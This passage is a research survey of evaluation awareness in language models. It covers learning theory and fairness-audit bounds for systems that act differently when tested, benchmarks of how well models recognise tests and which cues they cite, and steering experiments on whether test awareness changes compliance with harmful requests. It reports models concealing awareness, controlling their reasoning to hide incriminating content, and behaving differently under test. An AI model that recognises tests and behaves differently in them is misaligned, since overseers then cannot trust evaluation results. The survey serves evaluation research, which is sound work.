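3. The learner then discards everything except the counterexamples and starts again.

Each restart exposes at least one new false answer, so there can be no more restarts than false answers. Between restarts, the membership answers describe the target with some exceptions, so the class has to contain rules with exceptions. The class of finite automata does, so a learner can still identify them exactly with a malicious oracle. The class of single-threshold rules does not, because if a model with a threshold of 8 also refuses prompt 2, no threshold describes its behaviour.

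### The premises that evaluation awareness removes

Later work still typically limits the number of errors. For example, *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) lets an adversary corrupt "a certain number" of answers about a user's preferences. Evaluation awareness has no such limit, because a model that can tell tests from deployment could behave differently in the two settings on any number of inputs.

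The formulas still hold when ℓ is large, but they are no longer useful. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a model behaves differently in deployment on half of them, n(m + ℓ) is more than ten million membership queries, about ten times the number of inputs.

The limited oracle has the same problem. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves in deployment but can query it only in tests in effect gets "I don't know" for every input. For limited oracles, Angluin and colleagues also define a "nonstrict" standard of success, under which the final hypothesis may classify in any way the inputs that the oracle could not classify. This is reasonable for blurred digits, since it hardly matters how a program labels an image that people cannot read. But under this standard, any hypothesis about a model's deployment behaviour would count as correct.

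The tester also lacks truthful equivalence queries. The practical substitutes, red teaming and random sampling, both run as tests, so they miss any counterexample that exists only in deployment. The restart method would never restart, because its counterexamples and membership answers come from the same source and cannot contradict each other. A failure observed in real use would be a truthful counterexample, but it comes from outside the tests.

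The oldest of these theories does cover one form of evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises tests unreliably. Suppose it has an independent 30% chance of noticing the test on each run. Prompt 5 will then produce a refusal in about 30% of runs and an answer in the rest, and the majority response is the one the model gives in deployment. If the model notices 70% of the time, the majority response is misleading, but the disagreement between runs still shows that something is wrong. Repetition stops helping when recognition depends on the prompt itself, so that the model notices every time or never. That seems likely whenever an implausible detail in the prompt reveals the test.

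### Audits of a system that may differ afterwards

The closest developed theory comes from fairness audits of automated decisions. An auditor, such as a regulator, sends cases to a company's system and checks, for example, whether it approves two groups of applicants at the same rate. But the system that later makes the real decisions may not be the one that passed the audit. Yan and Zhang addressed this problem in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) restates their definition.

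The auditor inspects a set of cases S and sees the decisions of a system h. The deployed system may be any system h′ in a known class H that agrees with h on the inspected cases. These systems form the version space:

H(h, S) = { h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S }

Let μ be the property the auditor cares about, such as the difference between two approval rates. The audit has to meet two conditions. First, the value of μ measured on S must be within ε of its true value for h, which is the ordinary accuracy requirement. Second, any two systems in the version space must differ in μ by less than ε, which makes the audit "manipulation-proof". The largest difference in μ between any two systems in the version space is its diameter.

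An auditor therefore does not have to identify the system, as long as all the remaining candidates have nearly the same μ. In the eight-prompt example, let μ be the share of prompts that the model answers. A single-threshold model that answers prompts 4, 6 and 7 must have a threshold of 8 or 9, so μ is 7/8 or 1 and the diameter is 1/8. If all 256 patterns of answers and refusals are possible, the same three responses give no information about the other five prompts, so μ can range from 3/8 to 1 and the diameter is 5/8. Each further prompt reduces the diameter by 1/8, whichever prompt the auditor chooses.

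Godinot and colleagues prove the corresponding result for approval rates. If H contains every possible rule, the diameter is

2 − (share of the first group inspected + share of the second group inspected)

The formula depends only on how many cases the auditor inspects in each group, so no audit strategy can do better than random sampling with the same proportions, even one that chooses each question based on earlier answers. Random sampling still does poorly if the auditor inspects a tenth of each group, because the diameter is then 1.8 out of a maximum of 2.

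Their paper extends the conclusion to classes that can fit any audit set of up to a certain size and still be accurate on other cases, as large neural networks often can. An auditor who knows nothing about the class has to treat every rule as possible, so the first result applies directly. Someone testing a language model is in roughly this position.

Their experiments support the link between a model's flexibility and how much room an audit leaves for it to change. They tested 500 configurations of four types of model on three tabular datasets, with a tenth of the cases inspected. Linear models had little room to change on the two larger datasets. The most flexible tree-based models came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the three datasets. All of these models are tiny compared with a language model, so the argument for language models relies more on the theorem than on the experiments.

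### How much an audit of 100 cases leaves open

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a disparity can grow when an auditor can inspect only B cases. For example, a system might approve 250 applicants from each of two groups of 500, so the disparity in approval rates is zero. The auditor may choose 100 cases to inspect.

Let N be the number of cases in which a different decision would widen the gap in favour of the first group. These are the first group's 250 rejections and the second group's 250 approvals, so N is 500. The deployed system must repeat its decisions on the inspected cases, but at least N − B of the others remain open. Each of these can move the disparity by at least 1/s_max, where s_max is the size of the larger group. The disparity can therefore still rise by at least

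(N − B) / s_max = (500 − 100) / 500 = 0.8

In other words, a system that approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other could be consistent with everything the auditor saw.

The true figure in this example is slightly worse. The auditor can hold the increase to 0.8 only by using all 100 inspections on cases that would favour the first group, but with equal approval rates the gap could just as easily favour the second. Verma and colleagues give a separate bound for audits that inspect equal numbers from both groups and must measure a disparity close to the true one. If the audit must match the true disparity exactly, that bound is 0.9 in this example.

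If we knew that the deployed system was the one audited, a random sample of 50 cases from each group would estimate the disparity to within about 0.2, with 95% confidence. So most of what such an audit appears to prove comes from assuming that the system stays the same. Larger audits help only gradually. Inspecting 500 cases, half of the total, lowers the first bound to zero, but the bound for balanced audits is still 0.5.

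These are worst cases for a company that can deploy any rule. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most unequal logistic regressions and neural networks consistent with an audit, the disparities stayed below the theoretical bounds. Larger audits reduced the disparities but did not eliminate them.

Even this theory assumes that the deployed system repeats its decisions on the inspected cases, which is why it subtracts B. A tester of an evaluation-aware model cannot assume this, because the model can recognise tests and respond differently to the same prompts in deployment. B then drops out of the formula, and the possible increase in the example is N/s_max = 1, however many cases the auditor inspects. In the eight-prompt example, a model with separate thresholds for tests and deployment may answer any share of the prompts in deployment, from none to all, so the diameter is 1 before testing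 and remains 1 after all eight tests.

### Private knowledge and hidden questions

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, drop the assumption that inspected cases are safe. In their model, a platform may answer the auditor and its users differently in the same case. This setting is the closest to a model that behaves as f(x, z). The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they are plausible given its prior knowledge of the task, represented as a set of systems it could reasonably expect to see.

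They prove that prior knowledge does not help the auditor if the platform has it too, because the platform can then give answers that are both fair and plausible. A private set of cases with known correct decisions can help. If the answers on those cases contain more errors than a competent system would make, the auditor has reason to think that users are getting different answers. The method assumes that an honest platform's system is accurate enough to pass this check, since otherwise the auditor would accuse honest platforms too.

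The chance of detection depends on the distance δ between the correct decisions and the nearest set of decisions that would count as fair, and on the amount of error τ that the auditor tolerates. Detection is certain when δ equals τ and impossible when δ is zero. The experiments used photographs of celebrities and American census data on employment, with audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. In one of the four set-ups shown, the amount of unfairness that a platform could conceal shrank to zero as the audit grew. In the other three, a platform could still conceal some unfairness even in the largest audits.

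Safety tests resemble the case in which δ is zero. Refusing a dangerous request is usually correct, and it also passes the test. If a model refuses every such request during testing, its responses match the tester's private answer key, so the tester cannot use the key to detect that the model behaves differently elsewhere. To do that, the tester would need private knowledge of how this model responds in deployment. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe the equivalent for audits, a supply of the platform's genuine answers, as ideal but unrealistic.

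A more recent proposal, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), hides the auditor's questions. It cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked Japanese regulators' searches of its public ad library and deleted the scam advertisements those searches would have found. The regulators' results then no longer reflected the advertisements on the platform as a whole.

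Under the proposed protocol, the auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the provider records its decisions on all of them. The auditor then retrieves some of the decisions through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the provider from learning which ones. To pass with false answers, the provider has to spread them over the whole set.

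To catch false answers, the auditor includes k check cases whose proper answers it knows from elsewhere, for instance from the provider's public service. If a share r of the recorded decisions is false, and the provider fails to recognise a check case with probability q, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q × r)^k

Godinot and colleagues use this formula to compare an ordinary audit with their protocol, for a provider that needs to hide half of its system's disparity. With 50 check cases, the results include:

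| Dataset and groups compared | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending risk), by race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay (hate speech), by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection roughly doubles in the second and third rows, but it remains negligible in the third, partly because the smaller group makes up only 8% of the cases. The gains may also be overstated, because the theorem behind them gives a number of false answers that would be enough for a likely pass but does not show that fewer would fail. The 90% figure assumes that the provider hides the entire disparity across the candidate set, although it needs to hide only half to pass the audit.

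The protocol needs a cooperative provider, correct answers for the check cases, and a candidate set that represents real use. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the provider still knows the candidate set and that passing the check may mean little for cases outside it.

Hiding the questions would do little against evaluation awareness. If all the candidate prompts look like tests, a model with two thresholds uses its test threshold on all of them, whichever responses the tester reads. The check cases are more useful, provided their known answers come from ordinary use. With thresholds of 4 and 8, the model responds differently in testing and deployment to four of the eight prompts. A tester who knew the deployment responses to three prompts chosen at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one difference. If a model behaved differently on only 1% of a large set of prompts,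 the tester would need about 300 such responses for a 95% chance. These responses are hard to obtain, because the tester must observe the model in use or give it a test that it does not recognise.

### Where the comparison with audits breaks down

In these audit models, the deceiver is the provider, an organisation that knows about the audit and gains from passing it. Many remedies therefore aim to hold the provider to its answers. For example, researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs that a provider answered the auditor with the model it claims to use. A proof that the deployed system is identical to the audited one would solve the problem Yan and Zhang posed. It would not help with a model that has two thresholds, because such a model has the same weights in tests and in deployment and would pass the check without any deception by its developer. The developer may well be running the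 tests itself, and the responses would mislead it just as they would an outside auditor.

The audit bounds also assume an opponent who picks the worst system that the evidence allows. A model's response to context normally results from training, without anyone choosing it to be the worst case. A possible increase of 0.8 or 1 is therefore no guide to the likely size of the difference.

An honest developer can also provide evidence that is unavailable to the auditor in these audit models, such as records of real use. These records do not restore a general limit on the number of errors, but a response recorded in real use can contradict a test result, as the truthful counterexamples do in Angluin and colleagues' theory.

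## How well do current models recognise tests?

A model that deliberately keeps one threshold for tests and another for deployment must be able to tell the two apart. Researchers measure this ability by asking a model whether a transcript came from a test, by counting how often it suggests unprompted that it might be in a test, or by looking for signs of recognition in its internal activations. The last method requires access that outside testers rarely have.

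Most published figures come from asking models whether they are being tested and from recording their spontaneous remarks about it. These two measures can move in opposite directions. Between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, recognition in response to questions more than tripled, while spontaneous remarks fell by about four fifths.

### Asking about a transcript

Needham, Edkins and colleagues built the first systematic benchmark in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). As *EvalDetectBench* summarises it, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to classify them as tests or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.83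 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools.

*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with newer models and a revised method. It has 746 transcripts (413 from tests and 333 from deployment) and reports results for 12 judge models and 13 benchmarks. Many of the test transcripts come from benchmarks that developers now report when they release a model. The deployment transcripts come mostly from public collections of chats and coding sessions.

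A judge reads a transcript and answers up to five closed questions about it. Some are directly about whether the conversation was an evaluation, while others are less direct, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have affected anyone in the real world. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so three out of four gives 0.75.

Needham and colleagues used the same five questions for every model, chosen for their performance and cost on GPT-4.1. *EvalDetectBench* chooses questions separately for each judge. It tries every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts and keeps the combination with the highest AUROC. With 21,699 combinations, some will do well on a small sample by luck, so the paper also tests the chosen questions on transcripts not used to choose them. On those transcripts, sets of about four or more questions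 did at least roughly as well as the old fixed set. Using the fixed set instead lowers AUROC by between 0 and 0.08, depending on the judge. A ranking based on one set of questions therefore partly measures how well those questions suit each model.

| Developer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.88; Claude Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.78; GPT-5.1: 0.80; GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
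| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 0.87 |
| Four developers of open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

Newer models score higher within each closed family, but the trend is based on few models. Google has only two, and Anthropic's low score belongs to Haiku 4.5, which is smaller than Anthropic's other two, so size may explain part of the gap. All twelve judges came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so they don't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

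Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.89 means that it ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real interaction about nine times in ten, not that it recognises 89% of tests. Some of that separation may come from the mix of transcripts, since about 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the deployment transcripts. A judge that called every chat a test and every agentic transcript real would score 0.60, which makes 0.60 a fairer baseline here than 0.5. All twelve models score clearly above 0.60.

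### Traces of the model that wrote the transcript

Public collections of deployment transcripts include replies from many models. *EvalDetectBench* tested whether the model that wrote the replies affects how test-like a transcript seems. Six models judged deployment transcripts written by each of the same six, with about 50 transcripts for each of the 36 pairings. The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, though ideally it would have accounted for none, since all the transcripts came from real use. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like, and there was little sign that judges treated their own model family differently.

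Users of different models may bring different tasks, but this seems to explain little of the effect. The researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. When the judge replaced that reply with its own, the share of variance linked to the model that wrote the original reply fell from 2.8% to 1.0%. The order of the models also reversed, and without Opus 4.5's replies, its users' tasks looked the most test-like.

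This is a problem for the measurement because a model normally reads its own earlier replies, both in tests and in deployment. In a mixed collection, another model's style can look like a usable signal, although the model could not use it in practice. If most of the deployment transcripts came from Claude models, those transcripts would get lower scores and every judge would seem better at recognising tests. A different mixture can also change the ranking of the judges.

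One possible repair is to delete the end of a real conversation and have the judge write a new one, a technique OpenAI researchers proposed for building realistic test data. *EvalDetectBench* tried this with up to nine final messages. The original model's share of the variance stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%, with no steady decline as the judge replaced more messages. Presumably the earlier replies still carry the original model's style.

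The researchers recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own family where they exist. Otherwise, they apply a small statistical correction that shifts the scores for each group of transcripts slightly towards those the judge gives its own family. This raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six judges they could check it on, and brought the results close to those from own-family transcripts alone. The scores in the table above are uncorrected, so on this evidence the mixture of writers has made them too low.

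Any method that asks a model whether it is being tested may prime it to think of a test. AUROC removes part of this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if the question raises every score equally. But the order can change if the question raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations more than those of obvious tests.

The method also assumes that models answer honestly, an assumption that neither *EvalDetectBench* nor the earlier work has tested. The paper treats its scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being prompted. If a model understated its ability, that bound would be too low.

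Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that asking a model about a transcript does not show whether it recognised the test while answering the original prompt. This is true even if the model answers honestly, because the question is asked in a separate interaction.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

Models sometimes remark, unprompted, during the original interaction that they may be being tested. In an early example, Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted a piece of text as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. Researchers now usually have another model scan reasoning and replies for such remarks, and they call the frequency of these remarks the rate of verbalised evaluation awareness.

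The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used both methods on the same models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe its simulations, in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The institute later tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the same kind of setting, and Anthropic printed the results in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests:

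| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Classifies a single test as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being evaluated without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested much less often than Opus 4.5 did, but its answers to direct questions suggest that it was more aware of tests. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from deployment but "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

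The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates the gain in ability, though. A model that called every conversation a test would score 100% on this measure, so the figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Sonnet 4.5 classified single tests correctly slightly more often than Opus 4.5 did, but was ten points worse at picking the test out of a pair. The single-conversation figure therefore seems to reflect how readily a model answers "test" as well as how well it recognises tests. Pairs avoid this problem because exactly one of the two conversations is a test. On pairs, Opus 4.6 improved by eight points, which still contradicts the fall in remarks.

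Remarks give only a lower bound on recognition because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. The count also depends on whether testers can see the model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues counted no remarks from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* cites work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In Apollo's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Models that do not reason before they answer made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but they did not obviously behave as though they were unaware.

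If a model comments less often on being tested, it is not necessarily hiding something. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi expects later Opus models to recognise tests better but say so less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because once they recognise tests immediately, they no longer need to reason it out in words.

The test set-up can also lower the count. In the institute's simulations, another model, the simulator, plays the user and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. If the tested model voices suspicion, the simulator can go back and try a different message. The final version therefore tends to contain fewer such remarks than the abandoned ones, so Souly and colleagues report separate results for the final version and for the average over all versions.

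Some remarks are also weak evidence of what the model believes. The institute's researchers count a mention even if it is hypothetical or uncertain. They note that models often raise the possibility of a test, carry on with the task, and later reason as if the situation were real. The rate is therefore a lower bound on how often a model considers that it may be in a test, but not on how often it concludes that it is.

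### Rates in newer system cards

The rate of remarks depends on the tests as well as the model. Sonnet 4.5's rate is 11.4% in the table above. In the institute's earlier case study, it was 26.5% without reasoning and 36.3% with it, about twice the rates for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 (12.7% and 17.1%). In the later comparison, the two models are level.

Different evaluators can also get quite different impressions of the same model. The institute found remarks in 2.3% of its interactions with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research saw so much verbalised awareness in preliminary tests of two early versions that it gave no formal assessment. The summary it wrote with Anthropic says it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic also used a public set of test scenarios to run 362 simulated investigations of each of several developers'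 models. Opus 4.6 and other Claude models showed more verbalised awareness than their competitors. These results are compatible, but they make it hard to treat any one percentage as a property of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's later system cards do not describe a steady decline in models' remarks about being tested. Anthropic reports that verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 is "significantly higher than in prior models". In Claude Opus 4.8, it describes "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how outputs will be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. In Claude Mythos 5, it calls the rates of both evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading significant, and adds that the model does not always verbalise them.

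A model can also remark on being tested more often for reasons other than better recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports about 30% more such remarks from Claude Mythos Preview than from Opus 4.6. It attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and changes in how the model words them, rather than to a large change in how it reasons about tests.

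OpenAI uses a broader category, verbalised metagaming, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The card defines oversight gaming as acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of a test result. Elsewhere, OpenAI treats awareness of alignment tests as one of several forms of metagaming. Reasoning about what a grader will reward would count as metagaming even if the model never considered whether the interaction was a test, so a metagaming rate cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's figures for verbalised awareness.

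In the Astra card, OpenAI also finds that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low rate of remarks about being tested would therefore be weaker evidence of unawareness in Astra than in Sol.

The institute's figures for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are the most useful of these for comparing models, because one team applied both kinds of measurement to all three. The statements about Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview describe the direction of change from earlier Claude models but give no rate to compare with the institute's 2.3%.

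### The cues that models cite

Models respond to different cues in different kinds of test. Before training their own version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B, Donnelly and colleagues measured how often the original mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it, and how often it mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question.

| Material | Someone may be evaluating the model | The prompt looks like a test question |
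|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 2.5% | 43.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests with jailbreaks) | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The model often described exam questions as test questions but almost never remarked that someone was evaluating it. An exam question doesn't always mean an evaluation, since a student may paste one into a chat. Harmful requests, especially those with a jailbreak attached, prompted more suspicion about the purpose of the conversation.

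The last row provides a baseline for the others. The model raised the possibility of an evaluation in 9.5% of real conversations, so the HarmBench rate of 14.0% is only 4.5 points higher, and the AgentHarm rate is well below the baseline. WildChat conversations may look more suspicious than most real use, because the users were anonymous and many of their prompts resemble jailbreaks. Even so, the rate of such remarks in tests is weak evidence of recognition unless it can be compared with the rate in real conversations.

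When researchers ask models directly whether a transcript is a test, explicit mentions of grading are a prominent cue. In one *EvalDetectBench* transcript, the task is to make a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the instructions state that the final message will also be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as clear evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical, reasoning that people review real work too.

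GPT-5.4's answers also depended on whether the question was about the motive for a task or the origin of its transcript. For software repairs and professional tasks taken from benchmarks, it identified measuring performance as the motive in at most 5% of cases. When asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it named a benchmark in more than 89%. Both answers can be right, because a benchmark can consist of useful work.

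On two of the 13 benchmarks, all three leading judges (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered "test" to every question about every transcript. The hardest tests to recognise were simulated conversations in which another model plays the user, produced with Anthropic's open-source testing tool, Petri. On these, GPT-5.4 scored from 0.38 to 0.90 depending on the question, and Opus 4.6 scored from 0.78 to 0.96.

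These scores also need a comparison with real use. In the experiment with six writers and six judges, which used only two questions, the judges mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time. Still, the differences between benchmarks suggest that recognition depends heavily on the prompt, and when it does, repeating a test does not help.

Some cues are unintended results of poor test design. Anthropic found that during training, Opus 4.6 sometimes considered whether it was being tested when it had to query an empty database or prove a false theorem. A long, increasingly emotional conversation in which researchers wrote parts of the model's side had the same effect. Real users also have empty databases and make mathematical errors, so a model that relies on such cues will sometimes mistake real use for a test.

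Souly and colleagues separate cues that come from the environment, such as unrealistic tool outputs, from those that come from the task. They took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. Most models did worse than chance at picking the simulation out of a pair. The best model, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

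Accuracy on pairs is roughly comparable to AUROC, so this result is far below the AUROC of 0.95 that Needham and colleagues reported for agentic transcripts. Their tests and real sessions came from different sources, so the tasks could differ as well as the environments. The contrast suggests that models recognise agentic tests in large part by the task.

The institute's sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise as tests than its ordinary coding tasks, even in the improved environment. The models often cited high stakes and sensitive subject matter as reasons for their answers. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet give models many such tasks. They add that if these tasks became common in deployment, models would probably be just as suspicious of them there. A test that raised this suspicion would then still be a reasonable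 guide to how the model behaves in real use.

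## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

A model could recognise every test it meets and still respond exactly as it would in real use, and its answers would then be as useful to a tester as those of any fixed oracle. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose work Donnelly and colleagues summarise, therefore separate how recognisable a test environment is from how much a model tends to change its behaviour when it recognises one. They also introduce a benchmark, EvalAwareBench.

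The gap between tests and deployment depends on both. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, and f the share of real interactions that it mistakes for tests. Suppose the model fails (by carrying out a harmful request, for example) at rate a when it takes an interaction for a test, and at rate b when it does not. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

failure rate in deployment − failure rate in tests = (r − f) × (b − a)

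With r = 80%, f = 10%, a = 2% and b = 10%, the model fails in 3.6% of tests and 9.2% of real interactions, a gap of 5.6 points. If a and b are equal, there is no gap, however good the model is at recognising tests. If a is larger than b, tests overstate how often the model fails in real use. Recognition rates are evidence about r and f, but measuring b − a requires a different kind of study.

### Remarks about testing and safer behaviour

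The easiest way to estimate b − a is to sort a model's test runs by whether its reasoning mentions a test and compare its behaviour in the two groups. Donnelly and colleagues cite Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) for the finding that verbalised awareness often goes with safer behaviour across models.

But the same scenarios may prompt both the remarks about testing and the safer behaviour. This probably happened in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of research inside an AI company, where Souly and colleagues varied the purpose of the research that they asked models to help with. Some tasks had an ordinary goal, such as better performance in mathematics, and others had a sensitive one, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. The sensitive goals drew more remarks about testing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release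 Claude Opus 4.5 also refused those tasks far more often. Remarks and refusals would therefore be correlated across the pooled runs even if neither affected the other.

A made-up case shows how large such an illusion can be. Suppose a test set contains 100 blatantly harmful requests and 100 borderline ones, and a model mentions testing on 60 of the blatant requests and 10 of the borderline ones. It refuses 90% of the blatant requests and 30% of the borderline ones, whether or not it mentions testing. It therefore refuses 57 of the 70 requests on which it mentions testing (81%) and 63 of the other 130 (48%), a difference of 33 points, even though mentioning testing has no effect on whether it refuses.

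Reasoning about a refusal could also lead a model to suspect a test. A model that has already started to reason about why it should refuse may consider the user's possible motives, including testing. This may partly explain the increase in remarks about testing from Claude Mythos Preview, which came mainly from more refusals and changes in their wording.

The same three models provide both a correlation and an experiment in the work of Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, such as a request to draft a misleading post about vaccines. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organisation, and the other named an obviously fictitious one. Another AI model, acting as judge, read the reasoning and marked passages in which the tested model considered whether someone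 was testing it. The judge also recorded whether the model carried out the request:

| Model | Carried out, reasoning mentions a test | Carried out, no mention |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.4% | 43.4% |

In these figures, a model looks much safer when it suspects a test. Abdelnabi and Salem believe this is because the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful, and their own experiment supports this explanation.

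Another approach is to discard the runs in which a model mentions testing and check whether the result holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) does this for 15 models. Its measure of verbalised commitment in the models' reasoning is higher when a cue about preferences comes in the user's message than when a tool returns it. Without the runs flagged for mentioning testing, the difference shrank by at most 0.002 for any model, and for Kimi K2.6 it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. This is some evidence, though not strong, that test awareness did not produce the result. In 11 of the 15 models, a judge flagged fewer than 5% of runs in every condition, and removing 5% of runs can change a rate by only about five points. Runs in which a model recognised the test but did not say so also stay in the data.

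### Steering the same model in both directions

An experiment avoids the problem of shared causes by changing the model's apparent belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the prompt the same. Any difference in behaviour must then come from that change. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a linear probe to distinguish passages about testing from passages about the task itself, which it did with 93% to 95% accuracy. The probe gave them a direction in the model's activations associated with thoughts of testing. They then added this direction to, or subtracted it from, the 800 rows of the model's weights most closely aligned with it. Their method steers the model by editing its weights, whereas other methods change the activations while the model runs.

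The edits changed what the models wrote. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the unmodified QwQ-32B showed awareness of a test in its reasoning on 22.9% of prompts. Steering the model away from test awareness reduced that share to zero, and steering it towards test awareness raised it to 54.7%.

Whether the model's actions changed depended on how the researchers measured them. On the vaccine-style requests and on HarmBench, the judge recorded no significant change in how often models carried out the harmful task. In the table above, QwQ-32B was 22.4 points less likely to carry out a request when its reasoning mentioned a test, and on the vaccine-style requests steering raised the share of such reasoning from 0.8% to 57.9%. If the correlation were causal, steering should have lowered the share of requests carried out by roughly 13 points. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the judge may have missed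 partial compliance. But the same kind of judgement produced the correlation, so the more natural reading is that it mostly reflects which requests arouse suspicion.

They then used a measure that needed no judge. They wrote 150 more pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. One version of each task named a real university, such as Stanford, and the other named an invented one, such as "Test University". They gave the models a tool for producing the document, and a model counted as complying if it made a non-empty tool call.

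| Model | University | Steered away from test awareness | Unmodified | Steered towards test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

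QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model forged more documents when their test awareness was higher. In the earlier notation, a is larger than b, so a test that these models recognise would make them look more dangerous than they are. The correlation suggested the opposite for the same two models, although the tasks were different.

Qwen3-32B is an exception to this pattern. When Abdelnabi and Salem suppressed its test awareness, its compliance with the real-university tasks rose from 20.1% to 41.8%. They infer that hidden test awareness had been lowering the unmodified model's compliance. If so, an ordinary safety test would understate how often the model complies when it does not suspect a test. Steering it towards awareness changed compliance by only 2.1 points, or about three tasks out of 150.

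This result is the most worrying in the study and the most open to doubt. The reasoning of the unmodified Qwen3-32B showed test awareness on 22.9% of the vaccine-style requests and 13.0% of HarmBench. If the rate was similar on the university tasks, removing that awareness could raise compliance by at most about 23 points, even if every such run switched from refusing to complying. Compliance on the invented universities rose by 30.5 points, so the edit must have either removed recognition that the model had not written down or changed something other than recognition, such as the model's general readiness to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem also allowed the edits that reduced awareness to be up to five times as strong as those that increased it, which makes side effects more likely when reducing awareness. An edit of equal size in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

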